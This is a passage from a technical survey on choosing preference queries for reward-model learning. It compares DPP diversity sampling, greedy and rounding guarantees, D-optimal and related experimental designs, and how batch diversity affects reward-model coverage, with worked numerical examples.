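2. At the maximum, all queries with positive weight have the same slope, because otherwise moving weight from one to another would increase g. The chosen query's slope is therefore g.
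3. That slope is also the value of the new problem, in which the chosen query is already in the batch and the others keep their weights.
4. The other weights add up to k − v_i, where v_i is the chosen query's weight, but the new problem allows only k − 1. Rescaling them multiplies the value by ((k − 1)/(k − v_i))^(k−1), which is at least ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) and therefore at least 1/e.
5. Each choice thus loses at most a factor of e, and k choices lose at most e^k.

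Multiplying the exact losses from step 4, instead of rounding each up to e, gives k^k/k!. For ten queries, this is 2,756 rather than 22,026, so the proof supports a guarantee about eight times stronger than the stated one.

The argument works for any query with a positive weight, not just the one with the largest. Choosing the largest weight still helps, because the loss in step 4 shrinks as v_i grows and disappears when v_i reaches 1. In the example with the diagonal vector, the best weights are about 0.85 for each of the perpendicular vectors and 0.30 for the diagonal one. The method picks one perpendicular vector and then the other, which gives the best pair. If it had started with the diagonal vector, it would have ended at 0.605, as greedy selection does.

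The guarantee assumes that the solver finds the exact maximum of g each time. Biyik and colleagues approximate this maximum with a heuristic that takes steps based on random samples from a DPP. They compared rounding with greedy selection on 100 random pools of 200 queries with two features and equal scores. Rounding did at least as well in 93% of pools for batches of three, and in 97% of another 100 pools for batches of 20. These figures include ties and don't show how far either method fell short of the mode. For batches of three, an exhaustive search would have shown the shortfall, since each pool has only 1.3 million possible batches. Biyik and colleagues use greedy selection in their main experiments because rounding takes much more computation for large batches.

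Greedy selection has another theoretical advantage, a weak guarantee about learning. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues carries over the earlier theorem about removed volume, which applies if each batch contains the highest-scoring query. Greedy selection from the kernel normally picks that query first. Rounding has the better guarantee for the determinant, but it may leave that query out, as it leaves out the longest vector in the example, and then the theorem no longer applies. With γ = 0, as in the driving simulator, greedy selection loses the guarantee too, because every query looks equally good as a first choice.

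### Why the 63% guarantee does not apply

The 1978 theorem's 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't always apply here. The logarithm of the determinant is submodular, and taking logarithms doesn't change which batch is best or what greedy selection chooses. But the theorem also requires a monotone objective, and *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the log-determinant need not be monotone.

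For preference queries, the log-determinant never increases as queries are added, because each one multiplies the determinant by at most its squared score, and no score exceeds 1 bit. The empty batch has a determinant of 1 and a log-determinant of 0, so no batch can have a positive value. In the speed and lane example, using natural logarithms, the better speed question alone has a value of −0.21 and the diverse pair has −1.24. A DPP without a fixed batch size would give its highest probability to the empty batch. A guarantee of 63% of the best value also makes no sense when values are negative, because 63% of −1.24 is −0.79, which is higher than the best pair's value.

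We can make the log-determinant monotone by multiplying the kernel by a large enough constant c. Ohsaka notes that the 63% guarantee applies once the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least 1. Scaling the kernel multiplies every k-query determinant by c^k, which preserves the ranking of k-query batches but changes the ratios between their log-determinants. For the three-query example, again with a similarity of 0.1 between the lane question and each speed question, c = 30 is large enough.

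| Kernel multiplied by | Log-determinant, diverse pair | Log-determinant, near-duplicates | Near-duplicates' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.56 | 4.01 | 72% |
| 100 | 7.97 | 6.42 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 17.18 | 15.63 | 91% |

For batches of two, the theorem guarantees 75% of the best log-determinant. This rules out the near-duplicates at c = 30 but allows them at c = 100, although their original determinant is 21% of the best in both cases. The guarantee allows the determinant of the greedy batch to fall to a seventh of the best value at c = 100, and to about a seventieth at c = 10,000. A larger constant raises every other batch's log-determinant as a share of the best, which makes the guarantee less useful. Ohsaka calls approximation results for the determinant and for its logarithm "incomparable" because a guaranteed share of one does not imply the same share of the other.

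Algorithms for non-monotone objectives don't solve the problem. The 2022 survey mentions a randomised greedy algorithm that guarantees half the maximum, but only when the objective is never negative and the set can be any size.

### When a larger determinant means less information

*APReL* describes the mode as the batch that "optimally maximizes the diversity and the informativeness". This is true only of diversity as the kernel measures it, and a Gaussian kernel can assign low similarity to two versions of the same question.

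As with successive elimination, the clearest failure is selecting both a question and its reversal, ψ and −ψ, which provide exactly the same information about w. For example, ψ = (4, 0) and its reversal provide 0.87 bits each, and a question about another feature, ψ = (0, 3), provides 0.72 bits. With σ = 3, the similarity between the question and its reversal is 0.03, lower than the 0.25 between the questions about different features. The reversed pair has a determinant of 0.57 and the diverse pair has 0.37, although the reversed pair provides only 0.96 bits in total and the diverse pair provides 1.59. The reversed pair has the larger determinant for every σ and every positive γ, because its scores are higher and its questions are farther apart.

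Near-reversals should be common in practice. If a robot generates both trajectories in a pair by the same random process, ψ and −ψ are equally likely and have equal scores. When the most informative questions all test one direction, the shortlist will therefore contain a cluster around ψ and another around −ψ. The DPP would treat the clusters as unrelated and readily select from both.

One fix is to add the similarity between ψ_i and −ψ_j to the similarity between ψ_i and ψ_j, then rescale so that each query has a similarity of 1 to itself. The result is still a valid kernel. In the example, the reversed pair's determinant drops to zero and the diverse pair's becomes 0.31. Ordering each pair so that the option with the higher predicted reward comes first is less safe, because the most informative queries are often those with nearly equal predicted rewards. A tiny difference could then put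 two near-copies in opposite orders, which makes them look like reversals again.

A linear kernel that measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between feature differences also solves the problem with reversals. A question and its reversal have a similarity of −1, so 1 − S² is zero. The questions (4, 0) and (8, 0) have a similarity of 1 because they test the same weight, whereas a narrow Gaussian kernel would give them a low similarity. Together they provide 1.00 bits, hardly more than (8, 0) provides alone.

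With d features, at most d vectors can be linearly independent, so the linear kernel gives any larger batch a determinant of zero. With the driving simulator's four features, all batches of ten would tie at zero, and greedy selection could not rank the candidates for the fifth query. Repeating a question also makes the determinant zero, even when answers are noisy enough for asking twice to help. Squaring the cosines raises the limit to d(d + 1)/2, which is just enough for a batch of ten with four features. Regularised information matrices remove the limit by adding a constant to the diagonal.

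None of these kernels takes earlier answers into account. Suppose those answers leave only two candidates for the weights, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with equal probability. Questions with ψ = (4, 0) and ψ = (0, 4) then test the same thing, so asking both provides 0.96 bits, no more than asking either one twice. But the linear kernel gives them zero similarity, and a narrow Gaussian kernel gives them almost none.

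The opposite mistake occurs when the posterior has become narrow. Suppose a passenger's exchange rate between speed and smoothness could be anything from 0.50 to 0.53, and answers contain no errors. The best two questions ask whether the rate is above 0.51 and whether it is above 0.52. Each provides 0.92 bits alone, and together they provide 1.58. Their feature differences are 0.01 apart, so with σ = 0.25 the determinant is 0.001. Replacing one of them with an unrelated question that provides 0.1 bits raises the determinant to 0.008 but cuts the information to 1.02 bits. A fixed σ therefore becomes too wide as learning progresses, and the DPP stops selecting the questions that would refine the estimate.

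A kernel could avoid both mistakes by comparing predicted answers instead of feature differences. For each query, the learner computes the probability of the answer "A" under every posterior sample, then measures the similarity of two queries by the correlation between their probabilities. Reversed questions have a correlation of −1, and the two questions about (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a correlation of 1, so both pairs get a determinant of zero. The two exchange-rate questions have a correlation of only 0.5, and their determinant rises to 0.53. But for batches of about ten, the learner can compute joint mutual information directly from the same samples. The 63% guarantee for sequential greedy selection then applies directly to the estimated information, so the determinant is mainly useful for batches too large for that calculation.

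## Choosing comparisons by the determinant of the information matrix

A DPP scores a batch by how different its questions are under a kernel. Statisticians who design experiments instead use the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely we could estimate the reward weights from the answers. This determinant treats a question and its reversal as the same question, allows more questions than features, and gives sequential greedy selection the 63% guarantee. However, computing it requires the probability of each answer, which depends on the weights we want to learn.

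### The information in one answer

Under the Bradley-Terry model, let p be the probability that the person prefers the first option. The log-likelihood of the answer is log p if they choose the first option and log(1 − p) if they choose the second. Its slope with respect to w is (1 − p)ψ in the first case and −pψ in the second. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)ψψᵀ in both cases. This curvature shows how quickly candidate weights become less plausible as they move away from the best fit. Adding it up over a batch, without the minus sign, gives the information matrix

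M = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ.

After many answers, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately M⁻¹, and the volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√(det M). D-optimal design chooses the queries that maximise det M, which makes that region as small as possible.

A batch with fewer queries than features leaves some direction unmeasured, so its determinant is zero. Adding λI to the matrix solves this and amounts to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ for each weight. The score of a batch is then

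f(S) = log det(λI + M) − log det(λI).

The second term gives the empty batch a score of zero, as the 1978 theorem requires.

### Why greedy selection gets the 63% guarantee

Let M_S be λI plus the information matrix of the queries already in the batch. Adding a query with feature difference ψ gains

log(1 + p(1 − p) · ψᵀM_S⁻¹ψ).

The quantity ψᵀM_S⁻¹ψ is the variance of the estimated difference in reward between the two options. Greedy selection therefore picks the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, giving less weight to pairs whose winner is obvious.

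A variance cannot be negative, so no query has a negative gain and f is monotone. Each query adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to M_S, so the variance in any direction cannot rise. If each query's p(1 − p) stays fixed, its gain therefore never rises as the batch grows. This makes f submodular, and greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best score.

The calculation also stays fast for large batches, because the time to update M_S⁻¹ is proportional to the square of the number of features and doesn't depend on how many queries the batch already holds.

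The earlier pool with ψ = (4, 0), its reversal (−4, 0) and ψ = (0, 3) shows how this criterion differs from the Gaussian kernel. Let λ be 1 and every p be one half, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. The first question scores 1.61. Its reversal would add only 0.59, because ψψᵀ is the same for ψ and −ψ, while the question about the other feature would add 1.18. Greedy selection therefore picks the diverse pair, whereas the Gaussian DPP ranked the reversed pair higher.

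With four features and ten places in the batch, the linear kernel gave every batch a determinant of zero. With the information matrix, if each available question changes one feature by 4, the first question on a feature gains 1.61, the second 0.59 and the third 0.37. Greedy selection therefore picks one question on each feature, then a second on each, and fills the last two places with a third question on two of the features. Adding λI makes this possible and also satisfies Ohsaka's condition on the kernel's eigenvalues.

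The score also reflects the value of repeating a noisy question. When two questions each change a different feature by 1, asking one of them twice scores 91% as much as asking both, close to the 90% for exact mutual information. For changes of 4, the figures are 68% and 55%, so the log-determinant overstates the value of repetition when answers are reliable.

The guarantee applies to a logarithm, so it has the same weakness as the one for the scaled DPP kernel. If the best ten queries would shrink the region of plausible weights to a thousandth of its volume, the guarantee for ten queries ensures only a reduction to a ninetieth. The guarantee's strictness also depends on λ. The reversed pair scores 79% of the diverse pair's score when λ is 1, which the 75% guarantee for two queries would allow, but 59% with a much vaguer prior, λ = 0.01, which the guarantee rules out.

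### Average variance is not submodular

The determinant measures volume, but the average error may matter more. A-optimal design minimises the total variance of the weights, which is the trace of M_S⁻¹. V-optimal design minimises the average variance of a chosen set of reward differences. Adding a query never makes either criterion worse, but the gain from a query can increase as the batch grows.

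Suppose again that λ is 1 and every p is one half. A question with ψ = (6, 6) measures the sum of two weights. Adding it to a batch that contains only ψ = (0, 2) reduces the total variance by 0.78. If the batch also contains ψ = (0, 6), the reduction is 0.84, because we learn more about the first weight from the sum once we know the second. The question's log-determinant gain falls from 2.67 to 2.38.

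The effect is stronger if only the first weight matters. Then ψ = (0, 6) has no value on its own, but it makes the mixed question more informative, much as the control question helped with the annotator who may have misread the scale.

A weaker guarantee survives. Let s be the largest value of p(1 − p)‖ψ‖² in the pool. Adding a set of queries to a batch reduces the average variance by at most the sum of their first-order effects. One query alone achieves at least a fraction λ/(λ + s) of its own first-order effect. The gains of single queries therefore add up to at least that fraction of the set's joint gain, and the 1978 argument then guarantees greedy selection a share of at least

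1 − exp(−λ/(λ + s)).

With λ = 1 and p = ½, the guarantee is 55% if the longest feature difference is 1 and 18% if it is 4. It approaches 63% only when each answer adds little information to the prior.

### The weights depend on the unknown reward

The proof for the log-determinant assumed that p(1 − p) is fixed, but p depends on w. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so for feature differences of the same length, about 25 questions with an obvious winner provide as much information as one evenly matched question. An algorithm needs an assumed value of w to compute the score, and the 63% guarantee applies to the score at that value.

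Assuming w = 0 can change which query looks best. Suppose the first weight is really 1, and compare ψ = (10, 0) with ψ = (2.4, 0). If the algorithm assumes w = 0, every p is one half, and the information about the first weight is 25 for the longer difference and 1.44 for the shorter one. At the true weight, the longer difference provides only 0.0045, because the person almost never chooses the worse option. The shorter one, for which the person would choose the better option 92% of the time, provides 0.44, the most any single question about this weight can provide.

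Using the true weight would not always give the right ranking either. The information matrix measures how well an answer separates w from nearby values. If the weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the longer question reveals its sign and provides a full bit, while the shorter one provides 0.59 bits. A pair with an obvious winner is useless only if the learner already knows which option will win. Liu and colleagues caution that designs of this kind often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

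A worst-case bound holds for every w under which no reward difference in the pool exceeds B. Let κ be p(1 − p) at a difference of B, so that every factor lies between κ and 0.25. Reducing the factors by some proportion reduces the log-determinant by at most that proportion, so a greedy batch chosen with all factors at 0.25 still achieves at least 4κ × 63% of the best score at the true w.

| Largest reward difference | Better option chosen | p(1 − p) | Remaining guarantee |
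|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.01% |

The guarantee falls exponentially as the range of rewards grows, and a single pair with an extreme difference can lower it for the whole pool. Actual batches may be better than the guarantee, but the theorem does not ensure that they are.

### Designs fixed before any labels arrive

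Two papers from 2024 brought these methods to language models. Instead of building a batch greedily, both give each query a share of the labelling budget and use a convex solver to find the shares that maximise the log-determinant. Both start from a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960. When all answers are equally noisy, the average of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ, weighted by the shares, equals the number of features d for any set of shares, so the largest value in the pool is at least d. The D-optimal shares bring that largest value down to exactly d. Maximising the determinant therefore also minimises the largest variance of any estimated reward difference in the pool, which is the goal of G-optimal design.

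Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended the theorem to questions that ask a person to rank K answers. They replaced the factors that depend on w with a lower bound, which adds a constant to their error bounds. They also tried a more adaptive design and found that it didn't help when people compared two answers at a time.

A D-optimal design helps most when a useful question is rare. Suppose that 1,999 of the 2,000 questions in a pool test one feature and the last tests another. The last question has only a 39% chance of appearing in 1,000 random draws with replacement, whereas a D-optimal design gives it half the budget. In a test on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with 36 features, the design needed 300 labels to match what the closest competing methods, including random choice, achieved with 1,000. It also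 beat choosing questions from cluster centres. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the data simulated the answers, so the test does not show how well the method works when people's answers deviate from that model.

An optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different queries, where d is the number of features, however large the pool. But each query's optimal share of the budget is rarely a whole number of labels, and rounding every share up can add as many as d(d + 1)/2 labels. That is at most ten extra labels with four features, but it could be 8.4 million with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, far more than a typical budget. Designs with that many features therefore need a compressed feature vector or better rounding.

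Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use the same approach to choose all the comparisons before collecting any labels. They prove upper and lower bounds on the loss in reward that match up to constants and logarithmic factors. They assume that feature vectors and reward weights have length at most 1, so reward differences never exceed 2 and p(1 − p) never falls below 0.105. Because of this assumption, the exponential factor in the table does not appear in their bounds. Having the whole pool in advance matters, because they also show that no method is certain to learn the best responses if an adversary decides which pairs are available at each step.

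The number of possible questions becomes a problem when people rank several items at once, since there are 75 million ways to choose five items from 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) solves the D-optimal problem without listing every subset. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds a promising subset and shifts some of the budget to it.

Liu and colleagues later described a method that selects the annotator along with the comparison. If an annotator's choices depend on β times the reward difference, each answer contributes β²p(1 − p)ψψᵀ. An annotator with twice the β therefore provides up to four times as much information per answer on close comparisons. The advantage is smaller on easy comparisons, where that annotator's answers are more predictable. The greedy guarantee still holds if the factors β²p(1 − p) are fixed and each combination of query and annotator is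 treated as one item.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) combined D-optimal selection with randomised exploration for robots and other agents that learn by acting. According to *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026), this method relies on the submodularity of the D-optimal criterion, and the method's bound contains a factor that typically grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights.

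### Labelling the pairs whose winner is in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, question the criterion. D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty about reward differences, but predicting which option wins requires only the sign of each difference. A confidence interval from 1 to 5 is enough to determine the sign, while a much narrower one from −0.2 to 0.3 is not.

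Their goal is to get the sign right for every pair in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a design gives a pair's estimated difference a variance of v/n after n labels. The standard error falls below the true difference m once n exceeds v/m². The hardest pair therefore determines the number of labels, and the best design minimises

ρ* = min over shares, max over pairs, of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ / (w·ψ)²,

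where M is the information matrix per label at the true w. The denominator separates this from G-optimal design.

Because w is unknown, their algorithm starts with a warm-up that uses a G-optimal design. It then works in rounds, halving its precision target each time. Each round computes a new design from the latest estimate, collects labels, and sets aside the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds the target. At the end, it repeats every question from those rounds and fits the final model to the new labels alone, because the confidence bound requires questions chosen independently of the labels.

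With N pairs in the pool and a smallest difference of Δ, the number of labels is at most a constant times

(1 + ω)L(ℓρ* + ℓρ₀ + dγ/κ₀) + ℓr,

where the other quantities are as follows.

- ℓ = ⌈log(4/Δ)⌉ is the number of rounds, and L = log(2ℓ²N(N + 2)/δ) allows for errors across all pairs and rounds.
- γ is at most 64(d log 6 + log((N + 2)/δ)), and ρ₀ is 3γ times the smallest possible maximum of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ. This term keeps the estimate accurate enough for the confidence bound to apply.
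- κ₀ is the smallest p(1 − p) in the pool, which the warm-up needs to know in advance.
- ω is a rounding tolerance, and r = (d(d + 1) + 2)/ω is the minimum number of labels per round.

This bound depends on the particular pool and reward, while earlier ones covered only the worst case. As Δ shrinks, ρ* can grow as fast as 1/Δ² and dominate the other terms, but for moderate Δ those terms can be very large. In a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features and differences of at most 1, the warm-up formula requires about 6.5 million labels at 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun's practical version uses 75 for an experiment of that size.

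They also prove a lower bound for every method with the same reliability. Any such method must distinguish the true w from every alternative that reverses at least one pair. Ruling out an alternative takes many labels if it would produce nearly the same answers to the questions asked. The expected number of labels is therefore at least T* log(1/(2.4δ)), where T* is the value that the best design achieves against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

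To relate T* to ρ*, Zhao and Jun take the hardest pair and find the smallest change in w, measured by the information matrix, that reverses it. They show that this change alters the answers so little that T* is at least 8κρ*, with κ defined as in the table. The ρ* term in their upper bound is therefore within a factor of 1/(8κ) of the lower bound, apart from logarithms and constants. That factor is 1.2 when the largest difference is 2, 7 when it is 4, and about 2,750 when it is 10. The result does not cover the warm-up or the ρ₀ term, so it shows near-optimality only when near-ties account for most of the labels.

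Their second algorithm avoids the design problem and the need to know κ₀. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated reward difference|.

In one example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature. The true differences are all 1 except for the last, which is ε. A greedy G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels, ignoring logarithms. The new rule stops asking about a pair once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For ten features and ε = 0.1, these come to 1,000 and 110 labels, ignoring constants. A greedy D-optimal method would also spread its labels evenly here.

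Whether those savings matter depends on how the reward model is used. Getting the last pair wrong loses only 0.1 units of reward, but under this goal it counts as much as any other error. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses accurately, not just find the best one. The theory also assumes that there are no exact ties, since no number of labels can reveal the winner of a tie.

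The rule scores one pair at a time, so taking the 50 highest scores would repeat the mistake of top-k selection. However, the confidence width in each score depends on which questions are in the batch, so it can be updated before any answers arrive. A greedy version could add pairs one at a time, recomputing the widths after each addition and leaving the estimated differences unchanged.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2, collected labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with five alternatives, including random and D-optimal selection. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while choosing the smallest estimated differences started slowly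 and nearly caught up.

They attribute the first pattern to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels. Their formula does use the labels, through p(1 − p) at the current estimate. But that factor falls only from 0.25 to 0.197 as the difference rises from 0 to 1, so the labels may have had little influence on the selection.

They also used the trained models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, on average preferred the new rule's picks to those of all five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals in the comparison included zero.

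A third experiment compared the round-based algorithm with other selection methods on a synthetic pool of 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties, where the near-ties all tested the same direction. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated differences did far worse than the other methods because it kept selecting pairs that tested that direction and left many easy pairs uncertain. The round-based algorithm did best at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Methods were scored by the share of pairs whose estimated difference exceeded its confidence width. The algorithm optimises something close to this score, so the result is weaker evidence than held-out accuracy would be. Still, it shows that selecting near-ties without regard for direction can waste most of a large labelling budget.

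### A diversity term for choices among several options

Schacht and colleagues design questions for personalising an image generator. In each question, a user sees K images and picks a favourite. The information matrix for this choice is the covariance matrix of the images' feature vectors, weighted by the probability of choosing each image. With two images, this is p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where p is the probability of choosing the first image and ψ is the difference between the two feature vectors.

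The method replaces every choice probability p with 1/K to remove the dependence on w. With two options and a symmetric prior, 1/K is exactly the average of p, but the information depends on the average of p(1 − p), which is lower than the 0.25 this substitution gives. For example, if a weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the options differ by 4, p averages 0.5 but p(1 − p) is always about 0.018, so the approximation is about 14 times too high.

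Each of the K images comes from its own generator, and the method designs the K generators together. Let μ_q and C_q be the mean and covariance of the features that generator q produces. Schacht and colleagues derive the expected information per choice as

(1/K) Σ C_q + (1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (μ_i − μ_j)(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ.

The first term rewards variety within each generator. The second, called the diversity term, rewards generators for producing different outputs from one another. Diversity therefore comes from the information matrix itself, with no separate similarity kernel to choose or tune.

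However, the derivation mistakenly treats an image's features as independent of themselves when averaging the product of two feature vectors. The correct formula multiplies the first term by (K − 1)/K, so the printed version overstates diversity within generators relative to diversity between them, by a factor of two for pairs and by a third for choices among four.

Suppose, for example, that images have one feature, either +1 or −1. If one generator always produces +1 and the other always −1, the information is 1. If both choose at random, half of the questions compare images with the same feature value, and the expected information is 0.5. The printed formula gives both designs a score of 1. The corrected formula gives them different scores, but it is not concave, so the proof that the solver finds the best design no longer applies.

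Schacht and colleagues use a V-optimal criterion in their main experiments. The criterion is not submodular, but it doesn't need to be there, because the method optimises continuous distributions instead of building a batch greedily. GPT-4.1-mini simulated a user who chose among four images according to one of ten styles. After 50 rounds of six choices each, the learned reward predicted 60.4% of new choices, against 51.1% with random questions and 25% by chance. The V-optimal design did better than random questions in seven styles, by 28 points for cyberpunk, and worse in three, by 23 points for forest scenes. A paired t-test across the ten styles gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the average advantage could be due to chance.

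## How much reward model coverage a diverse batch buys

Coverage describes how tightly a batch limits the errors that matter when people use the reward model. A large determinant means the region of plausible reward weights has a small volume, but the region can still be long in one direction. The model may then be badly wrong about responses that differ in that direction.

### Width and reward error

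For a batch of k queries with feature differences ψ₁ to ψ_k, let

V = λI + ψ₁ψ₁ᵀ + … + ψ_kψ_kᵀ.

This is the regularised information matrix with each answer given a weight of 1 instead of p(1 − p). The width of a reward difference ψ is

√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

A batch's coverage for a task is the largest width among the reward differences the task involves, so a smaller number means better coverage.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that width limits the error. Their result assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the choice of questions does not depend on the answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ then satisfies, for every ψ,

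|ŵ·ψ − w·ψ| ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/κ² + λR²) · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where d is the number of features, R is the greatest length the reward weights can have, κ is p(1 − p) at the largest possible reward difference, and C is an unspecified constant. (They state the result for the average of the ψψᵀ terms, and this is the equivalent for their sum.) The proof limits how far ŵ can be from w when V measures the distance, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns that limit into one for each ψ.

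Only the last factor depends on which questions are in the batch, so halving a width halves the error bound. The bound is very loose. With four features, 95% confidence and reward differences of at most 2, the first square root is about 25, even without the λ term. If C is 1, a width of 0.41 limits the error to about 10, which is useless because the differences themselves are at most 2. Limiting the error to 1 would take about 2,500 questions that each change one feature by 1.

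Zhao and Jun use a sharper bound that multiplies the width by 2.4 · √(log(2(m + 2)/δ)), where m is the number of distinct questions. It puts p(1 − p) back into the matrix, drops λ, and holds for one reward difference chosen in advance. However, it applies only once the questions in the batch have very small widths. With two features and evenly matched options that differ by 1, it starts to apply at about 2,040 answers per feature, where the bound is 0.24. Widths are therefore useful for comparing small batches, but they don't guarantee that any small batch is good enough.

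### Ten questions on one feature or five on each of two

A reward with two features illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of diversity. Let λ be 1, and let each question change one feature by 1.

| Batch | Width for the first feature | Width for the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten on the first feature | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Five on each feature | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Ten questions on the first feature give V diagonal entries of 11 and 1, so the widths are 1/√11 ≈ 0.30 and 1. Five questions on each feature make both entries 6 and both widths 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. Compared with the first batch, the diverse batch makes the worst width 59% smaller and the best width 35% larger.

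As batches grow, splitting questions evenly across features greatly reduces the width for features that would otherwise be neglected, while only modestly increasing the best width. With 1,000 questions, concentrating on the first of two features gives widths of 0.03 for that feature and 1.00 for the second, while an even split gives 0.045 for both. An even split makes the best width at most 41% larger with two features, and at most √d times as large with d features.

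A weight of 1 per answer is too high, because under the Bradley-Terry model the weight is at most 0.25. The concentrated batch of ten therefore has widths of at least 0.53 and 1.00, and the diverse batch has at least 0.67 for both. At these minimums, the diverse batch's largest width is a third smaller than the concentrated batch's.

### Variety that leaves the width unchanged

Ten driving questions can each show a different road and different weather, yet all compare only a faster car with a slower one. If speed is the first feature, the widths are 0.30 for speed and 1.00 for the second feature, the same as if the person had answered one question ten times.

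Adding prompts doesn't necessarily add coverage either. If the two replies to each of 1,000 prompts differ only in length, we learn only how much people value length. New prompts add coverage if the same difference corresponds to different features, for example if the reward model has separate features for story length and summary length. A single prompt can also cover several features if its replies differ in several ways.

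Widely spread embeddings can similarly fail to give good coverage. Anything the two replies share cancels in the feature difference ψ, so the replies can range over the whole embedding space while every pair differs in the same direction. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires feature differences that vary in every direction to learn the reward, and separately requires behaviours that vary in every direction to learn how the environment responds.

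Even widely spread feature differences can leave some features untested. Suppose a batch of six questions about three features contains three copies of ψ = (1, 0, 0) and three of its reversal. The average distance between its questions is 1.20, higher than the 1.13 for a batch with two questions on each feature. But the first batch's widths are 0.38, 1.00 and 1.00, while the second's are 0.58 for all three features. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) also favours the log-determinant over pairwise distance and cosine dissimilarity. In the paper's three-dimensional toy problem, D-optimal design moved weight towards rare directions and improved results under the least favourable reward.

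### When diversity buys nothing

If a robot will only choose between behaviours that differ in the first feature, the second width is irrelevant. The concentrated batch then has better coverage, with a first width of 0.30 against 0.41 for the diverse batch.

Most tasks are less extreme. Suppose that 90% of the robot's choices involve the first feature and 10% involve the second, and we want to minimise the average squared width. The best split of ten questions is eight on the first feature and two on the second, which gives 0.133. An even split gives 0.167 and ten questions on the first feature give 0.182, so some diversity helps here, but the most diverse batch is not the best.

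Selecting for diversity also helps little when a random batch is already diverse. If half of a large pool tests each feature, ten randomly chosen questions give an average worst width of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for an exact split. With 1,000 questions, random selection is only about 1% worse. This may partly explain why *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little or no benefit from active selection. The paper tested only one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

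Random selection covers rare features poorly. If only 5% of the pool tests the second feature, ten random questions miss it 60% of the time. A random batch of 1,000 includes about 50 questions on that feature, which gives a width of 0.14, three times the width from an even split. The benefit of selecting for diversity therefore depends on how unevenly the pool covers the features that matter.

### The best determinant and the smallest worst width

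D-optimal design maximises the determinant, while coverage depends on the largest width in the pool. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem shows that the D-optimal shares of the labelling budget also minimise the largest ψᵀM⁻¹ψ in the pool, where M is the average of ψψᵀ over the questions asked. That minimum is d, the number of features, so if n questions follow these shares exactly, no width in the pool exceeds √(d/n). With two features and ten questions, the limit is 0.45, and the regularised width of 0.41 falls within it.

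Small batches often can't match the shares exactly, because each question must be asked a whole number of times. Take a pool with ψ = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and choose three questions with repeats allowed. Asking one of the first two questions twice and the other once gives V its largest determinant, 6, and a worst width of 0.71. Asking each question once gives a slightly smaller determinant, 5.96, but also a smaller worst width, 0.65. With fewer questions than features, M has no inverse and the theorem gives no limit.

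The guarantee for greedy selection doesn't carry over to width either. In the two-feature example, the log-determinant score is 2.40 for ten questions on the first feature and 3.58 for five on each, so the concentrated batch reaches 67% of the best score. The guarantee for ten questions is 65%, so a batch that never tests the second feature would satisfy it. Greedy selection would actually choose five on each.

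The theorem also covers only the feature differences in the pool and assumes equally noisy answers. Design is harder for language models because it involves choosing prompts as well as pairs of replies to the same prompt. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, first find a design over the replies to each prompt, then choose the shares for the prompts. They guarantee a largest squared width of about d²/n, which is weaker than d/n, and leave open whether a better design exists. With 4,096 features and a million labels, the width is roughly 4 under the d²/n bound and 0.06 under d/n.

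### Which directions need coverage

Whether theory calls for a diverse batch depends on which reward differences the data must cover. The strictest condition is uniform coverage, which *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* states as a minimum amount of variation in every direction of the feature space. A batch with five questions on each feature meets this condition, but a batch with ten questions on a single feature doesn't.

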